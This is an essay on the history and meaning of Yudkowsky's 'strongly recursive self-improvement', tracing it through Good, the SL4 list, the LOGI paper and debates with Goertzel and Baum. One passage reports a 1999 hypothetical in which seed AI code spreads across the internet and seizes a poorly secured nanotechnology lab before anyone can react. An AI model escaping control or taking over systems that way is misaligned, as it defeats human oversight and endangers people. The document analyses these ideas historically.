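# Yudkowsky's idea of strongly recursive self-improvement, and whether it is possible

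## Where did the idea come from?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system's improvements to itself make it better at making further improvements. For example, an AI might rewrite its own planning code, then use the better plans to find its next rewrite. Memorising another thousand chess openings would not count, because it would not make the AI better at improving itself. Speculation about such machines is nearly as old as the computer. Around 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher then aged about twenty, set out to build one. In a paper written in 2002, he distinguished a weak form of self-improvement, in which the intelligence that does the improving stays roughly constant, from a strong form, in which that intelligence grows too. People have disagreed ever since about whether the strong form is possible. They argued at first on two mailing lists, and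 the economist Robin Hanson debated the question with Yudkowsky at length in 2008.

### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind, so people would never need to invent anything after the first such machine. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, introduces the subject with Good's passage.

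Good was hopeful about the prospect and opened the paper with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. His conclusion came with the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, which later quotations often drop. The idea was not entirely new in 1965. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) traced it to a 1951 lecture in which Turing expected thinking machines to surpass human abilities soon after they appeared, and to a 1959 paper by Good.

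A machine that can design a better machine sets off an explosion only if each generation improves on the last by enough to keep the process going, and the argument's three steps don't guarantee that. The process also starts from a machine already far above human ability, which someone must first build. Yudkowsky later proposed starting with a machine below human level that changes itself until it passes that level.

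Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote about the idea after Good and before Yudkowsky. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he quoted Good's passage and used the word "Singularity" for the arrival of superhuman intelligence. The people who adopted the word in the 1990s held much of their discussion by email.

### Two mailing lists

The Extropians list belonged to the Extropy Institute, a group of transhumanists, who want technology to lift the biological limits on human life and thought. Two graduate students started the institute with no money, as one of them recalled in the Roots of Progress newsletter. Max More, the institute's president, dated the start of the list to 1991 or 1992. Its early readers and writers included Hanson, the cryptographer Hal Finney and the novelist Charles Stross. Vinge joined a two-week discussion of the Singularity there in September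 1998, and the fifteen posts selected in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) include two by Yudkowsky.

During those weeks Hanson asked Yudkowsky what grounds he had, other than analogy with earlier growth in intelligence, for expecting a machine's intelligence to grow extremely fast. Yudkowsky (1998) answered on 8 September, "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work." He meant a seed AI, an AI designed to understand and modify itself and so improve itself recursively. For example, a seed AI might be worse than its programmers at most tasks but able to find a slow routine in its own source code, write a faster one, and use the time saved to look for another slow one.

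Yudkowsky argued that no process in nature optimizes itself as a seed AI would, so observing natural processes could not show how fast or how smoothly a seed AI would improve. Evolution optimizes humans, but it is a separate process from them. It would remain separate even if people took control of their own genes and began to influence it. The later distinction between weak and strong self-improvement is recognisably the same contrast, worded more carefully.

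Hanson had replied in advance with three lessons he drew from experience: people try the easy, large improvements first, growth comes from a whole economy improving together, and most growth consists of many small steps. Yudkowsky agreed that human evolution had proceeded in small steps over the past 50,000 years, but thought that over longer periods, and in the history of AI, progress had come in breakthroughs with long bottlenecks between them.

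Yudkowsky based his position on a design that nobody had built, which is weak support for a forecast, and he admitted that he was not certain. He expected people to spend a long time adding computers and adjusting the code before the program's improvements began to lead to further improvements. In *Singularity Analysis*, he even granted that a seed AI's progress could stall, quite possibly at exactly the human level.

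If self-improvement did not stall, Yudkowsky expected what people on these lists called a hard takeoff, a fast rise from roughly human to far superhuman ability within one project. Yudkowsky (1999) gave a one-sentence example in an August email, in which seed AI code spreads over the world's computer network, reaches a nanotechnology laboratory with poor internet security, and completes the takeoff before anyone has time to panic. He qualified the example by adding, "Or at least that's the idea."

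In the spring of 1999 Yudkowsky started a second, restricted mailing list for people who wanted to bring the Singularity about. The rules in *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999) required members to discuss specific efforts and hold their futuristic debates elsewhere. People discussed theory on another list, SL4, which carried its first message on 6 February 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*.

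The name stands for "shock level 4". Yudkowsky had ranked ideas about the future by how startling most people find them, and a person's shock level was the highest rank they could consider without being startled. The highest, level 4, covered the Singularity and minds far beyond human ones. In October, Yudkowsky (2000) observed that nearly everyone used the scale to describe what fascinated them, which he had not intended. By his own definition, he put New Agers at about minus three, because pyramids could still impress them.

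SL4 was therefore a list for people who already thought superhuman AI was worth discussing. When Yudkowsky (2002) announced its first online chat, he called SL4 a "topic focus" list, with moderation and a preference for advanced questions over basic ones. He posted there constantly, as did Ben Goertzel, who had been chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind and was developing his own AI designs. Over the years the list also attracted Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography. In February 2002, Goertzel and Yudkowsky were discussing on the list which milestones a seed AI would pass. Goertzel sorted kinds of self-modification by how deep in the system the changes reach, and Yudkowsky (2002) replied by distinguishing "weakly" from "strongly" self-improving processes.

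### An institute to build a seed AI

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) argued that a seed AI was urgent because of nanotechnology, the construction of devices with molecular precision. He expected nanotechnological weapons to become capable of destroying humanity, and he wanted at least one mind to exist beforehand with enough power to prevent it. He therefore set 2010 as the target for finishing a seed AI, and preferred 2005. He chose these dates because he estimated that the work had to be done by then to be finished before such weapons arrived, and he did not claim that they were the most likely dates.

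When Yudkowsky first drew up the plan, he thought a true mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding. Volunteers would develop the core architecture as open-source software, as they had developed Linux, and companies would build a new industry on it. He suggested starting with AI that helps programmers find errors. The industry's profits and extra programmers would support further work until a final, separately funded project could run the seed AI on powerful hardware.

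According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000. Yudkowsky then declared much of his plan obsolete. He believed he now understood seed AI better and that it might take fewer resources than he had supposed, so a private research team could design one in three stages, with the open-source industry as a fallback. The institute therefore originally aimed to build a self-improving AI itself. It took its present name, MIRI, in 2013, and EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* describes its mission as developing formal tools that make the design of AI systems safer and more reliable.

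A machine that can rewrite itself can also rewrite its goals, on purpose or by mistake. Yudkowsky used the name Friendly AI for an AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay that way as it changes itself. If it cares about human welfare, it must care just as much after it replaces the code it uses to make decisions. Yudkowsky wrote nearly 300 pages on the problem in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001).

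Yudkowsky kept revising these documents, so giving a single year for each can mislead. He wrote the first version of an essay called *Staring into the Singularity* in November 1996. *The Plan to Singularity* carries copyright dates of 1999 and 2000. It predates the institute's founding but contains a note about the institute because he kept changing it until April 2001. He rushed out version 2.0a of his technical design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, on 18 May 2000 to have it ready for a meeting of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. *Creating Friendly AI* followed in 2001. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), usually shortened to LOGI, set out his theory of mind for a volume that Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing. The passage on weak and strong self-improvement is from this paper and existed by 27 February 2002, when he quoted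 it to Goertzel.

### Why they expected readable code

In all of these texts, people would write the AI's program deliberately, part by part, and the AI would then read and revise those parts. Today's leading AI systems are built differently. Engineers write a comparatively short program that trains a neural network, and the network's abilities end up in billions of numbers, called weights, which no person wrote and which researchers can only partly interpret. A reader who assumes the early texts are about systems like today's will find some of their arguments puzzling.

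One reason for the expectation was Yudkowsky's view that a real mind would take a tremendous amount of original programming. In the *Plan*, he rejected two recipes that he attributed to earlier AI research, which combined a few simple principles with either a great deal of hardware or a great deal of knowledge. He thought the founders of the field had favoured such theories because they promised success with small teams and feeble computers, which were all the founders had. Good had held a related view in 1965. He expected the designers of an ultraintelligent machine to need a better understanding of the human brain or of human thought, and he offered a theory of how groups of nerve cells represent meaning as a step towards that understanding.

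Yudkowsky also thought that an AI would be unusually well suited to programming. Humans have a visual cortex, which is specialised for sight, but nothing comparable for code, so he compared a human programmer to a blind painter. An AI could have a "codic cortex" that perceived the structure of programs directly, and might therefore write code well while it was still weak in other areas. This is important to the case for a seed AI, because a machine that excels at programming first can start to improve itself long before it matches humans in general.

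Yudkowsky also had a precedent in mind: Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed from the late 1970s. It worked with rules of thumb called heuristics and could modify them. Yudkowsky called it the best existing example of a seed AI and pointed to its results in game-playing and computer chip design. But he acknowledged in *Singularity Analysis* that Eurisko could not program new domains for itself. It improved within the subjects Lenat had given it and depended on him for new ones.

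In his 1998 exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky counted neural networks, alongside Eurisko, among the few big successes in AI's history, and he remarked that some fields advance slowly because they have the right principles but too little computing power. But a neural network would have trouble modifying itself. A program that opens its own source code finds routines with names and purposes, whereas a network that examined its own weights would find a mass of numbers whose separate roles are obscure. LessWrong's *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a later entry in the reference wiki of the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, concludes that neural networks would have a harder time improving themselves than an AI designed to do so. According to the entry, the same applies to Cyc, Lenat's huge hand-written store of common-sense knowledge, so even a hand-written system would have to be designed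 to revise itself.

LOGI contains Yudkowsky's fullest attempt at such an arrangement. He divided general intelligence into many specialised processes that depend on one another, and described them on five levels: code, sensory modalities (faculties such as vision that each handle one kind of input), concepts, thoughts and deliberation. An AI built on this scheme would have identifiable parts at every level. It could rewrite one of them, compare its performance before and after, and restore the old version if its performance got worse.

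## What did "strongly recursive self-improvement" mean?

In the third part of LOGI, Yudkowsky assumed that someone had built an AI with general intelligence and asked what would happen once it began to rework its own parts. He thought that processes that had already sped up, such as human evolution or the growth of human knowledge, were poor guides to the answer, and he distinguished weakly from strongly self-improving processes to explain why.

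### The improver and the content base

The distinction depends on dividing a process into an improver, which finds and makes the improvements, and a content base, which the improver works on. When a cook revises recipes, the cook is the improver and the recipes are the content base.

In a weakly self-improving process, the improver is separate from the content it improves, and its intelligence stays roughly the same. The content can still grow at an accelerating pace, because each addition makes others easier. Yudkowsky's examples were the evolution of the human family and the growth of human culture.

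In human evolution, natural selection was the improver and genes were the content base. Adaptations for language and intelligence made further adaptations possible and tended to increase the advantage of greater intelligence, but natural selection itself did not change. Mutations were still random, selection could test nothing smaller than a whole organism, and the process had no foresight.

The genetic code shows how limited natural selection is as an improver. It uses 64 codons, or groups of three DNA bases, to specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Giving a spare codon to a new amino acid would widen the range of possible proteins, but it would also ruin almost everything the organism already makes unless millions of other changes happened at once. Natural selection can't plan coordinated changes, which human engineers do routinely. Yudkowsky granted that evolution sometimes produces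 genomes in which later mutations are more useful, but he did not think this made evolution an intelligent designer.

In human culture, brains are the improver and knowledge is the content base. Knowledge makes more knowledge easier to acquire. A person who has learned algebra can go on to learn calculus, and then use calculus to learn mechanics. Yudkowsky described culture as growing exponentially with "essentially constant brainware". By his figures, modern humans had existed for 50,000 to 100,000 years, which was long enough for selection to adjust existing traits but hardly long enough for it to build complex new mental machinery.

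A weakly self-improving process can therefore still be fast and powerful, since one took people from stone tools to computers. It also involves feedback, but only within the content. Knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, while the brains that produce it remain much as they were.

In a strongly self-improving process, improvements to the content have "direct positive feedback on the intelligence of the underlying improving process". Yudkowsky's only example was a seed AI, since he still held that nothing in nature resembled it. The AI's intelligence does the improving, and its code is part of the content being improved, so a single change can affect both. If the AI speeds up the routine that searches its memory, it recalls relevant facts faster in all its work, including the next rewrite. A physicist who learns a new theorem also gains something useful, but her neurons still fire at most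 about 200 times a second.

In Yudkowsky's scheme, a change to an AI adds more intelligence the deeper it is made. He later wrote, in 2006, "The further down you reach, the more power." The lowest level consists of computational subsystems, such as a memory search. These give rise to cognitive talents, such as a knack for noticing analogies. Talents and acquired expertise together produce skill in a particular domain, such as programming. In ordinary learning, skill in a domain leads only to more expertise. In a seed AI, skill at programming could also improve the talents and eventually the subsystems beneath them, though each deeper level requires a more intelligent AI.

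He wrote this in reply to the AI researcher Eric Baum, who had told him on SL4 that he saw no real distinction between the two forms. Yudkowsky stood by his definitions but amended some of the wording. He now called the growth of culture "accelerating" rather than exponential, and he was no longer sure that human evolution had accelerated at all. LOGI had described the elements of a content base as interacting "synergetically", a word he now regarded as a synonym for "magically" because it explained nothing. The most important amendment was to the statement that a seed AI is a strongly self-improving process. He now said only that it should be possible to construct some kinds of minds that are, which turned part of the definition into a claim that needs an argument.

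### A caution about prediction

Yudkowsky uses the phrase "strongly recursive self-improvement" when discussing what people can infer from history. He says analogies with human culture cannot show that such a process will have "an exponential lower bound during early stages" or an exponential upper bound during later ones. Something grows exponentially if it keeps doubling in equal periods of time. A lower bound would mean the AI improves at least that fast, and an upper bound would mean it improves no faster.

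His reason was that the intelligence that built culture was powerful from the start and stayed the same, while a seed AI's intelligence would start very weak and could then rise. Early on, a seed AI might therefore progress much more slowly than culture did, and later much faster.

Two equations, which do not come from LOGI, illustrate the reasoning. In them, *C* is the amount of useful content, *I* is the intelligence of the improver, and d*C*/d*t* and d*I*/d*t* are their rates of change over time.

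Weak form: d*C*/d*t* = *I* × *C*, and d*I*/d*t* = 0

Strong form: d*C*/d*t* = *I* × *C*, and d*I*/d*t* = *g*(*C*, *I*)

In both forms, *C* appears on the right-hand side because existing content makes new content easier to produce. In the weak form, *I* is constant, so the content grows exponentially. In the strong form, *I* also changes, according to some rule *g* that connects improvements in the content to the improver's intelligence.

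Suppose, with invented figures, that human intelligence gives *I* a value of 2 per cent a year, so that knowledge doubles about every 35 years. A young seed AI with an *I* of 0.1 per cent would take almost 700 years to double its content. If its *I* later reached 50 per cent, the doubling time would fall to about 17 months. Someone who used the human doubling time to predict the AI's progress would greatly overestimate it at first and greatly underestimate it later.

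The equations don't guarantee that *I* will ever reach 50 per cent. Whether it does depends on *g*, which could shrink to zero while the AI is still weak, and LOGI gives no formula for *g*. A single number is also a crude measure of intelligence, especially in a theory that treats intelligence as the product of many different processes.

The sentence in LOGI therefore means that enthusiasts cannot cite the explosive growth of culture as proof that a seed AI will take off, nor can sceptics cite the millennia that culture needed as proof that a seed AI will be slow. Later summaries often leave out this caution. LessWrong's entry on recursive self-improvement, for example, describes an agent that improves its ability to improve itself as getting "exponentially more improvements" from each step than from the one before. The sentence in LOGI does not support this or any other growth law.

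In the wording that Yudkowsky quoted to Goertzel in February 2002, the improver in the weak cases did not gain power "during the timespan considered". LOGI leaves out that qualification. The timespan matters because the human brain is the content that evolution improves in one of his examples and the improver in another, culture. Over five million years of evolution, by LOGI's figures, prefrontal capacity grew sixfold relative to other primates. The brain hardly changed during the last 50,000 years, when culture was what it improved. Human history as a whole therefore includes a large increase in the improver's intelligence, but culture did not cause it.

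Yudkowsky expected more of seed AI than this caution implies. Later in the same part of LOGI, he found it hard to believe that the strong form would proceed at the weak form's characteristic speed, and he saw no grounds for expecting an AI to stay near the human level for long. The difference between the two forms was only one of his reasons, which also included the speed of transistors and an AI's ability to add hardware. He admitted that nobody knew at what point an AI could keep improving without help, or how fast it would progress from there.

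### Self-encapsulation

At first, all of a seed AI's components come from its programmers. When the AI improves a component, it becomes one of that component's causes. Yudkowsky called this change self-encapsulation. From then on, anything that makes the AI more intelligent also improves one of the component's causes, so the AI may be able to improve the component again.

Suppose an AI has rewritten its own memory search, and its programmers then give it a better planner. Using the new planner, the AI reexamines the memory search and finds a faster method it had missed. The programmers' one improvement has led to a second. For a third to follow, the faster search would have to help the AI find something else to improve. It may find nothing, especially if the memory search is the only part it understands well enough to rewrite.

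Yudkowsky himself said that a secondary improvement need not lead to a tertiary one. He thought that as long as the AI had taken over only a few small components, the secondary effects would probably be small compared with the programmers' own work. How far an improvement spreads depends on how many components the AI has already reworked, and at which levels.

Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a row of dominoes. It is easy to picture one domino falling, but the arrangement determines whether it falls alone, knocks over a few others, or takes down the whole row. He also compared it to a ladder that a climber can keep climbing only if each rung reveals enough opportunities to reach the next.

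As self-encapsulation shows, "strong" means that the feedback goes to the intelligence of the improver. It doesn't specify how much feedback there is. An AI could therefore fit the definition of a strongly self-improving process and still stop improving after two rounds.

### The epochs

LOGI describes a seed AI's development in stages called epochs. Yudkowsky arranged them on four scales: how well the AI understands code, how far its improvements lead to further improvements, how much of the work it does compared with its programmers, and how intelligent it is overall. He kept the scales separate because progress on one does not ensure progress on another. For example, an AI that understands code well enough to invent a new algorithm may still invent worse algorithms than its programmers do.

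On the scale for self-improvement, the AI starts with a few rigid routines, applies them everywhere, and then has nothing left to do. An optimizing compiler works this way. It translates a program into machine instructions and makes them run faster, but it doesn't change the program's design.

In the second epoch, the AI searches through possible changes, much as a traditional chess program searches through possible moves. More computing power sometimes yields more improvements, but the computing power needed grows exponentially while the gains grow only linearly. If each improvement takes ten times as much computing power as the one before, a thousandfold increase yields only three more. The search can also find only certain kinds of improvement, however much computing power the programmers supply.

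In the third epoch, the AI programs well enough to see many complex improvements at any moment, although they may be minor. It seldom runs out of them before the programmers make it more intelligent, which lets it see new ones. In the fourth epoch, some of the AI's own changes make it smart or creative enough to see improvements it could not have seen before. Until then, only the programmers could do this.

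The scale for how programmers and the AI divide the work begins with an epoch in which the AI makes no noticeable difference, because a programmer with an ordinary compiler would do just as well. In the second epoch, the AI can improve a handful of its components. Its contribution is so small that it is useful only as a measure of progress, though very occasionally a major improvement by the programmers triggers another by the AI.

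In the third epoch, the AI contributes significantly, but development remains what Yudkowsky called "strongly" programmer-dominated. The AI may have taken over a good part of the work, and may even depend on its own programming to keep functioning, but the programmers' creativity is still responsible for almost all of the progress. The share of the work an AI does is therefore a poor measure of how much it contributes to making itself more intelligent.

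In the fourth epoch, development is "weakly" programmer-dominated. The AI and the programmers now make roughly the same kinds of improvement, but the programmers stay ahead because they are better at it, there are more of them, or the AI is slow. "Strongly" and "weakly" here describe the programmers' lead, not the two forms of self-improvement. An AI whose development is weakly programmer-dominated is therefore closer to powerful self-improvement than one whose development is strongly so.

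The list stops there, before the stages at which the AI would contribute as much as its programmers and then more. Yudkowsky pointed out this gap and said that the field of AI generally treated the subject as taboo. The scale for self-improvement likewise ends before "open-ended self-improvement", at which an AI would no longer need programmers. By the time such an AI had made all the improvements it could see, it would have become intelligent enough to see new ones. The scale for overall intelligence ends at "infrahuman" AI, which has a mind of the same basic character as a human one but substantially inferior.

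He discussed the missing stages in the pages after the list, so the omission was a matter of presentation. But it leaves the most controversial part of the process without any detailed description. The epochs cover a long period in which people do most of the work, and end where the intelligence explosion would begin.

### No cheap way to achieve AI

Yudkowsky rejected the idea that programmers need only write a simple program that can modify itself and then wait. He wrote that recursive self-improvement is "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve ..."

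An AI can use its intelligence to help build itself only once it has some, and at first it will have very little. A weak AI can understand only small parts of any complex system, including itself. Yudkowsky therefore expected a young seed AI to work on small pieces of itself, using simple measures of success that its programmers supplied. It could still be useful, since it would not get bored with tedious details, but progress would come almost entirely from the programmers.

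His other writings from the period give the same impression. In November 1999 Yudkowsky, who claimed to have invented the term "seed AI", already required such an AI to understand its own source code. In *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001), the first two milestones on the way to a seed AI were to get the parts working in isolation, and then to get them working together to produce a single thought that the programmers had choreographed in advance. Neither milestone included self-improvement. In an email of 19 February 2002, he guessed that general intelligence would take 80 per cent of the effort of building a seed AI, self-improvement 10 per cent and Friendliness the remaining 10.

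These percentages were a guess about a machine that did not exist, but they indicate his priorities. LOGI has the same proportions. Most of the paper is a theory of general intelligence, and self-improvement comes in only near the end.

Yudkowsky allowed one exception, that a process with no intelligence at its core could in theory produce general intelligence, as natural selection did. He thought it better to aim for general intelligence first, partly because he could not see how to fit such a process within human morality.

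### Goertzel's three grades of self-modification

LOGI's examples of the weak form are a species and a civilisation, so how to classify a single mind that learns is not obvious. The February exchange on SL4 supplied an answer. Goertzel had described three grades of self-modification by imagining three kinds of brain. The first is like the human brain, whose basic learning algorithms stay fixed while it learns and changes its higher-level ways of learning. The second could give itself new neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons, or alter how its neurons conduct. The third and most radical could rebuild itself molecule by molecule and replace its neurons with different structures.

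Yudkowsky matched the human kind of brain with weak self-improvement and the other two kinds with strong self-improvement. He equated weak self-improvement with "learning processes". He thought changing neurotransmitters corresponded roughly to deliberately changing cognitive content, and molecular rebuilding corresponded to deliberately changing source code.

This broadened the definition in LOGI, where the improver in a weak process is external to the content, as natural selection is external to genes. When one person learns, the improver and the content are in the same head, but the person still counts as weakly self-improving because the basic mechanisms of learning stay the same. The distinction therefore depends on whether the improver's intelligence changes, not on whether the improver is inside the system.

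Christian Szegedy, another member of the list, writing from the University of Bonn, objected within the hour that the grades rested on a confusion between the material a system consists of and its abstract structure. He argued that almost any reasonably complex system is a universal Turing machine, which means that it can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A brain that rebuilt its neurons could therefore be more efficient, but it could not compute anything new. Even to show that the grades differ in efficiency, someone would have to choose relevant tasks, define a measure of efficiency and prove the difference, and such proofs are extremely hard to find.

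Goertzel had said that a mathematical version of his grades was possible and that he might attempt it the following month. In March he wrote a longer treatment, *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification* (Goertzel 2002), in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment. A system can become more intelligent through changes in its state or in its patterns of operation, and he distinguished the two. He also tried to define a deeper kind of self-modification, which he called "substructural", in which a system changes its basic components. His example was a person who adds a computer chip to her brain and can then multiply two nine- or ten-digit numbers in a tenth of a second.

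Goertzel considered his attempt only partly successful. He could not say how adding the chip differed in kind from learning a new mental skill, since each makes new activities possible. The difference seemed to him mainly one of extent, which is close to what Szegedy had argued. But he also held that a finite system can improve only so far without changing its basic components. He acknowledged that nobody had yet used his formal definitions in a calculation or a proof.

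Szegedy's objection weakens the three grades more than it weakens the idea of strong self-improvement. Two improvers may be able to compute the same things, but they differ enormously in practice if one needs a day to find an improvement and the other needs a thousand years. An AI that repeatedly made itself more efficient at finding improvements would satisfy LOGI's definition without computing anything that was impossible before. But the objection does expose a practical gap, because without an agreed measure of the improver's intelligence, nobody can determine whether a particular change has raised it.

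Goertzel's own AI project is an example of how hard the classification can be. In the first experiments, his system, Novamente, would not rewrite its C++ source code, but it would rewrite its "schema", programs in a special high-level language that controlled its thinking. A schema would at first run about a hundred times slower than an equivalent C++ program, and he hoped to reduce the gap to a factor of ten. One correspondent thought this wasteful in a system meant to improve itself. Samantha Atkins defended the plan, arguing that people and AIs both need clear, manageable tools for design work, and that someone could recover much of the lost speed later.

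Novamente's rewriting of its schema looks like ordinary learning under Goertzel's grades, because the underlying machinery stays fixed. It could still be strong self-improvement under LOGI's definition, because the schema control the system's thinking and better schema could make it better at writing schema. Knowing whether a change happens in the source code or in a layer above it is therefore not enough to tell whether it is strong self-improvement.

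### Four cases

LOGI applies these definitions to compilers and human culture. The table adds two more cases, a student and an AI that rewrites its learning algorithm.

| Case | Improver | Content base | Does the improver become more intelligent? | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizing compiler | Fixed routines | Another program | No | Neither |
| Student | The brain's basic learning mechanisms | Knowledge and skills | No | Weak |
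| Scientific community | Human brains | Shared knowledge and methods | No | Weak |
| AI rewriting its learning algorithm | The AI | Its own code | Only if the new algorithm helps it find further improvements | Strong, on that condition |

An optimizing compiler is not even weakly self-improving, because speeding up one program does not make the next one easier to speed up. Even if the compiler processes its own source code, the new copy runs faster but makes exactly the same improvements as the old one, so another pass achieves nothing. Some programs change themselves without becoming more capable, such as the computer viruses described by Yampolskiy (2015), which rewrite their code to evade detection.

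A student improves in the weak sense, because what she learns this year helps her learn more next year while the basic mechanisms of her brain stay the same. If she bought Goertzel's chip, she would still be improving only in the weak sense, because somebody else would have made the improvement and she would then go on learning as before. She would become strongly self-improving if she designed the chip herself and used her new abilities to design a better one.

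A larger scientific community generally discovers more, but growth does not make the scientists' brains more intelligent, and Yudkowsky thought that numbers were a poor substitute for intelligence. He wrote that six humans have a fair advantage over one human, but one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees. Scientists also build instruments and computers that take over some of their reasoning. The community counts as weakly self-improving only if those tools belong to the content base and not to the improver.

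An AI that rewrites its learning algorithm seems to be the clearest example of the strong form, but whether it qualifies depends on the details. If the new algorithm makes the AI better at recognising faces but no better at programming, the AI is no better at improving itself. The improvements may also come from a part of the AI that never changes. Goertzel described such a design, which would need a computer with almost unlimited power. A fixed "metaprogram" examines every possible program up to some enormous length and selects a simple one that would have served the system's goals well in the past. The selected program runs the system until the metaprogram finds a better one.

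Such a machine could behave more and more intelligently without limit and still be only weakly self-improving, because the metaprogram that improves it stays the same. It would become strongly self-improving if the selected program could rewrite the metaprogram to choose better successors. Goertzel believed that a practical AI would need the same division between a current program and a metaprogram to surpass its creators, but with a metaprogram far more efficient than exhaustive search.

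## Is the line between weak and strong self-improvement real?

Goertzel's machine with a fixed metaprogram gives a reason to doubt Yudkowsky's distinction. If a machine can grow more intelligent without limit, it is hard to see why one unchanging part should count against it. Eric Baum, who had written *What is Thought?*, a book about the mind, raised a similar doubt with Yudkowsky on SL4 in July 2006. He had enjoyed LOGI, but he could find no real distinction between weakly and strongly self-improving processes and asked for clarification. On 14 July, Yudkowsky quoted Baum's letter and answered it passage by passage.

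### A fixed part at the top

Baum suggested that the top level of an intelligent system, which chooses among the options the other parts offer, may, and perhaps must, contain very little knowledge. His example was the auctioneer in what he called a Hayek system, where separate modules make bids. The auctioneer is a fixed piece of code that picks the highest bid, and it contains no information about what the modules do or how they do it. The whole system becomes more intelligent when better modules join, without any change to the auctioneer.

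The name refers to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central authority could run an economy because the necessary knowledge is scattered among the people in it. Baum thought a very smart top level was impossible for much the same reason. Even if programmers could keep improving the top level, they could presumably get an equally powerful intelligence by leaving it alone and improving the levels below. He believed evolution had worked this way. Bacteria already had a unit that picked the best option according to simple signals of pain and reward, and later evolution mainly improved the information reaching it.

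Yudkowsky thought Hayek's argument showed only that the top level cannot be as smart as the whole system, and that the top level could still be very complex. The highest level of organisation in a market economy is far more complex than any human planner, so a critic could just as easily blame the failure of planned economies on a top level that was too simple. He also doubted that the brain has a single top level. He thought the limbic system, which he described as the ancient centre of the brain's goals, could be called the top as reasonably as the prefrontal cortex, which people use to reflect on themselves.

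His main reply was that top levels have little to do with self-improvement. An agent can use all of its intelligence to improve itself, and it matters little which level makes most of the improvements or which level is improved. Suppose one module in Baum's system is good at writing other modules. It writes a better planner, and with the planner's help it writes a better version of itself. The auctioneer accepts both because they make higher bids. The system has become better at improving itself, even though its top level has not changed.

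This is a good answer, but it shows that LOGI's definition needs care. A strongly self-improving process can contain a part that never changes, provided that part contributes little to finding improvements. Goertzel's machine remains weakly self-improving because its metaprogram does the entire search, whereas Baum's auctioneer does almost none of it. Even so, a simple fixed part can hold a system back. If the auctioneer's rules favour only modules that help the system play chess, a module that improves the system's programming will survive only if that also improves its chess.

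A part can also be fixed only temporarily. In September 1999, Yudkowsky pointed out that a mind looks at and modifies one subsection of itself at a time. Most of the improver therefore stays the same during any single rewrite, so the distinction between weak and strong self-improvement has to depend on what the improver can change over many rewrites.

### Culture and the brain beneath it

In LOGI, human culture is a weak process because knowledge grows while brains stay the same. Baum thought this underestimated culture. Language let people pass on what he called thought-programs, which millions or billions of brains then improved in small steps. He thought this was enough to explain the gap between human and ape intelligence.

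One of his examples was theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. He suggested that humans inherited some of this ability and added to it by thinking about the problem and passing on their progress, for instance in bedtime stories and fiction. Another example was the axiomatic method, in which a mathematician states a few assumptions and derives everything else from them. Somebody had to discover that method, and everyone who learns it gains a new way to reason. If such discoveries improve intelligence "in a core way", as Baum claimed, then culture improves the intelligence that produces it, which looks like strong self-improvement.

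Yudkowsky conceded part of this. Evolution can store only about one bit of information in the genome per generation, so he found it plausible that much of the mind's software is cultural. He also allowed that a human who grew up in isolation might not be much more capable than a chimpanzee. But a human who grew up in total darkness would be blind, and that doesn't mean the software of the visual cortex is stored in light. In his view, genes build a brain that needs culture to develop, just as they build a visual cortex that needs light.

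He compared the instructions people give one another to levers on an enormously complex machine that they did not build. A person told to try to falsify her theories may learn something important about how to think, but carving the same words on a rock does nothing to the rock. He thought early AI researchers had copied the levers without the machine when they wrote what they knew about being a scientist into code, so their programs did not become scientists. The bonobo Kanzi learned to communicate with humans and picked up some interesting parts of human culture, but he could not learn enough to go to college.

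Yudkowsky gave another reason to think the brain matters more than culture. If most of the important complexity were cultural, a sufficiently different human culture should seem more alien to us than bonobos do. He found it hard to imagine such a culture, though he admitted he might just lack imagination.

These replies show that culture needs a human brain to work on, but not that culture leaves people's ability to make discoveries unchanged. The example of falsification suggests that culture does change this ability. A physicist who knows calculus and experimental method will find things that an equally gifted Roman could not. Whether culture is a weak process therefore depends on what counts as the improver. Culture has improved the improver many times if that includes the methods the brain has learned, but has left it unchanged if it is only the brain's circuitry.

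### How far down a mind can reach

Baum's remaining argument was that evolution, LOGI's other example of a weak process, also gets better at evolving. For instance, it finds meaningful chunks that it can combine in new ways, as a programmer reuses tested routines. He compared this to improving the lower layers of an intelligent system, which might help as much as any change at the top.

Yudkowsky did not answer this point separately, but he could reply from LOGI that selection still tests whole organisms and has no foresight, however useful the variants have become. Baum had nonetheless identified a real intermediate case, in which one part of the improver changes and another part does not. Sexual reproduction evolved, and by shuffling two parents' genes it changes which variants natural selection can test.

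When Baum asked for a clear distinction, Yudkowsky gave what he called a "cheap shot" reply, challenging Baum to think his neurons into running at 200 megahertz instead of 200 hertz, a millionfold increase. People also can't think their neurons into doing arithmetic without noise, or make their brains a hundred times larger by thinking, although hard drives grew by about that factor every ten years. Yudkowsky then extended the argument from hardware to what he called firmware, the brain's built-in programs. Evolution produced both, so he thought it a good bet that the firmware left as much room for improvement.

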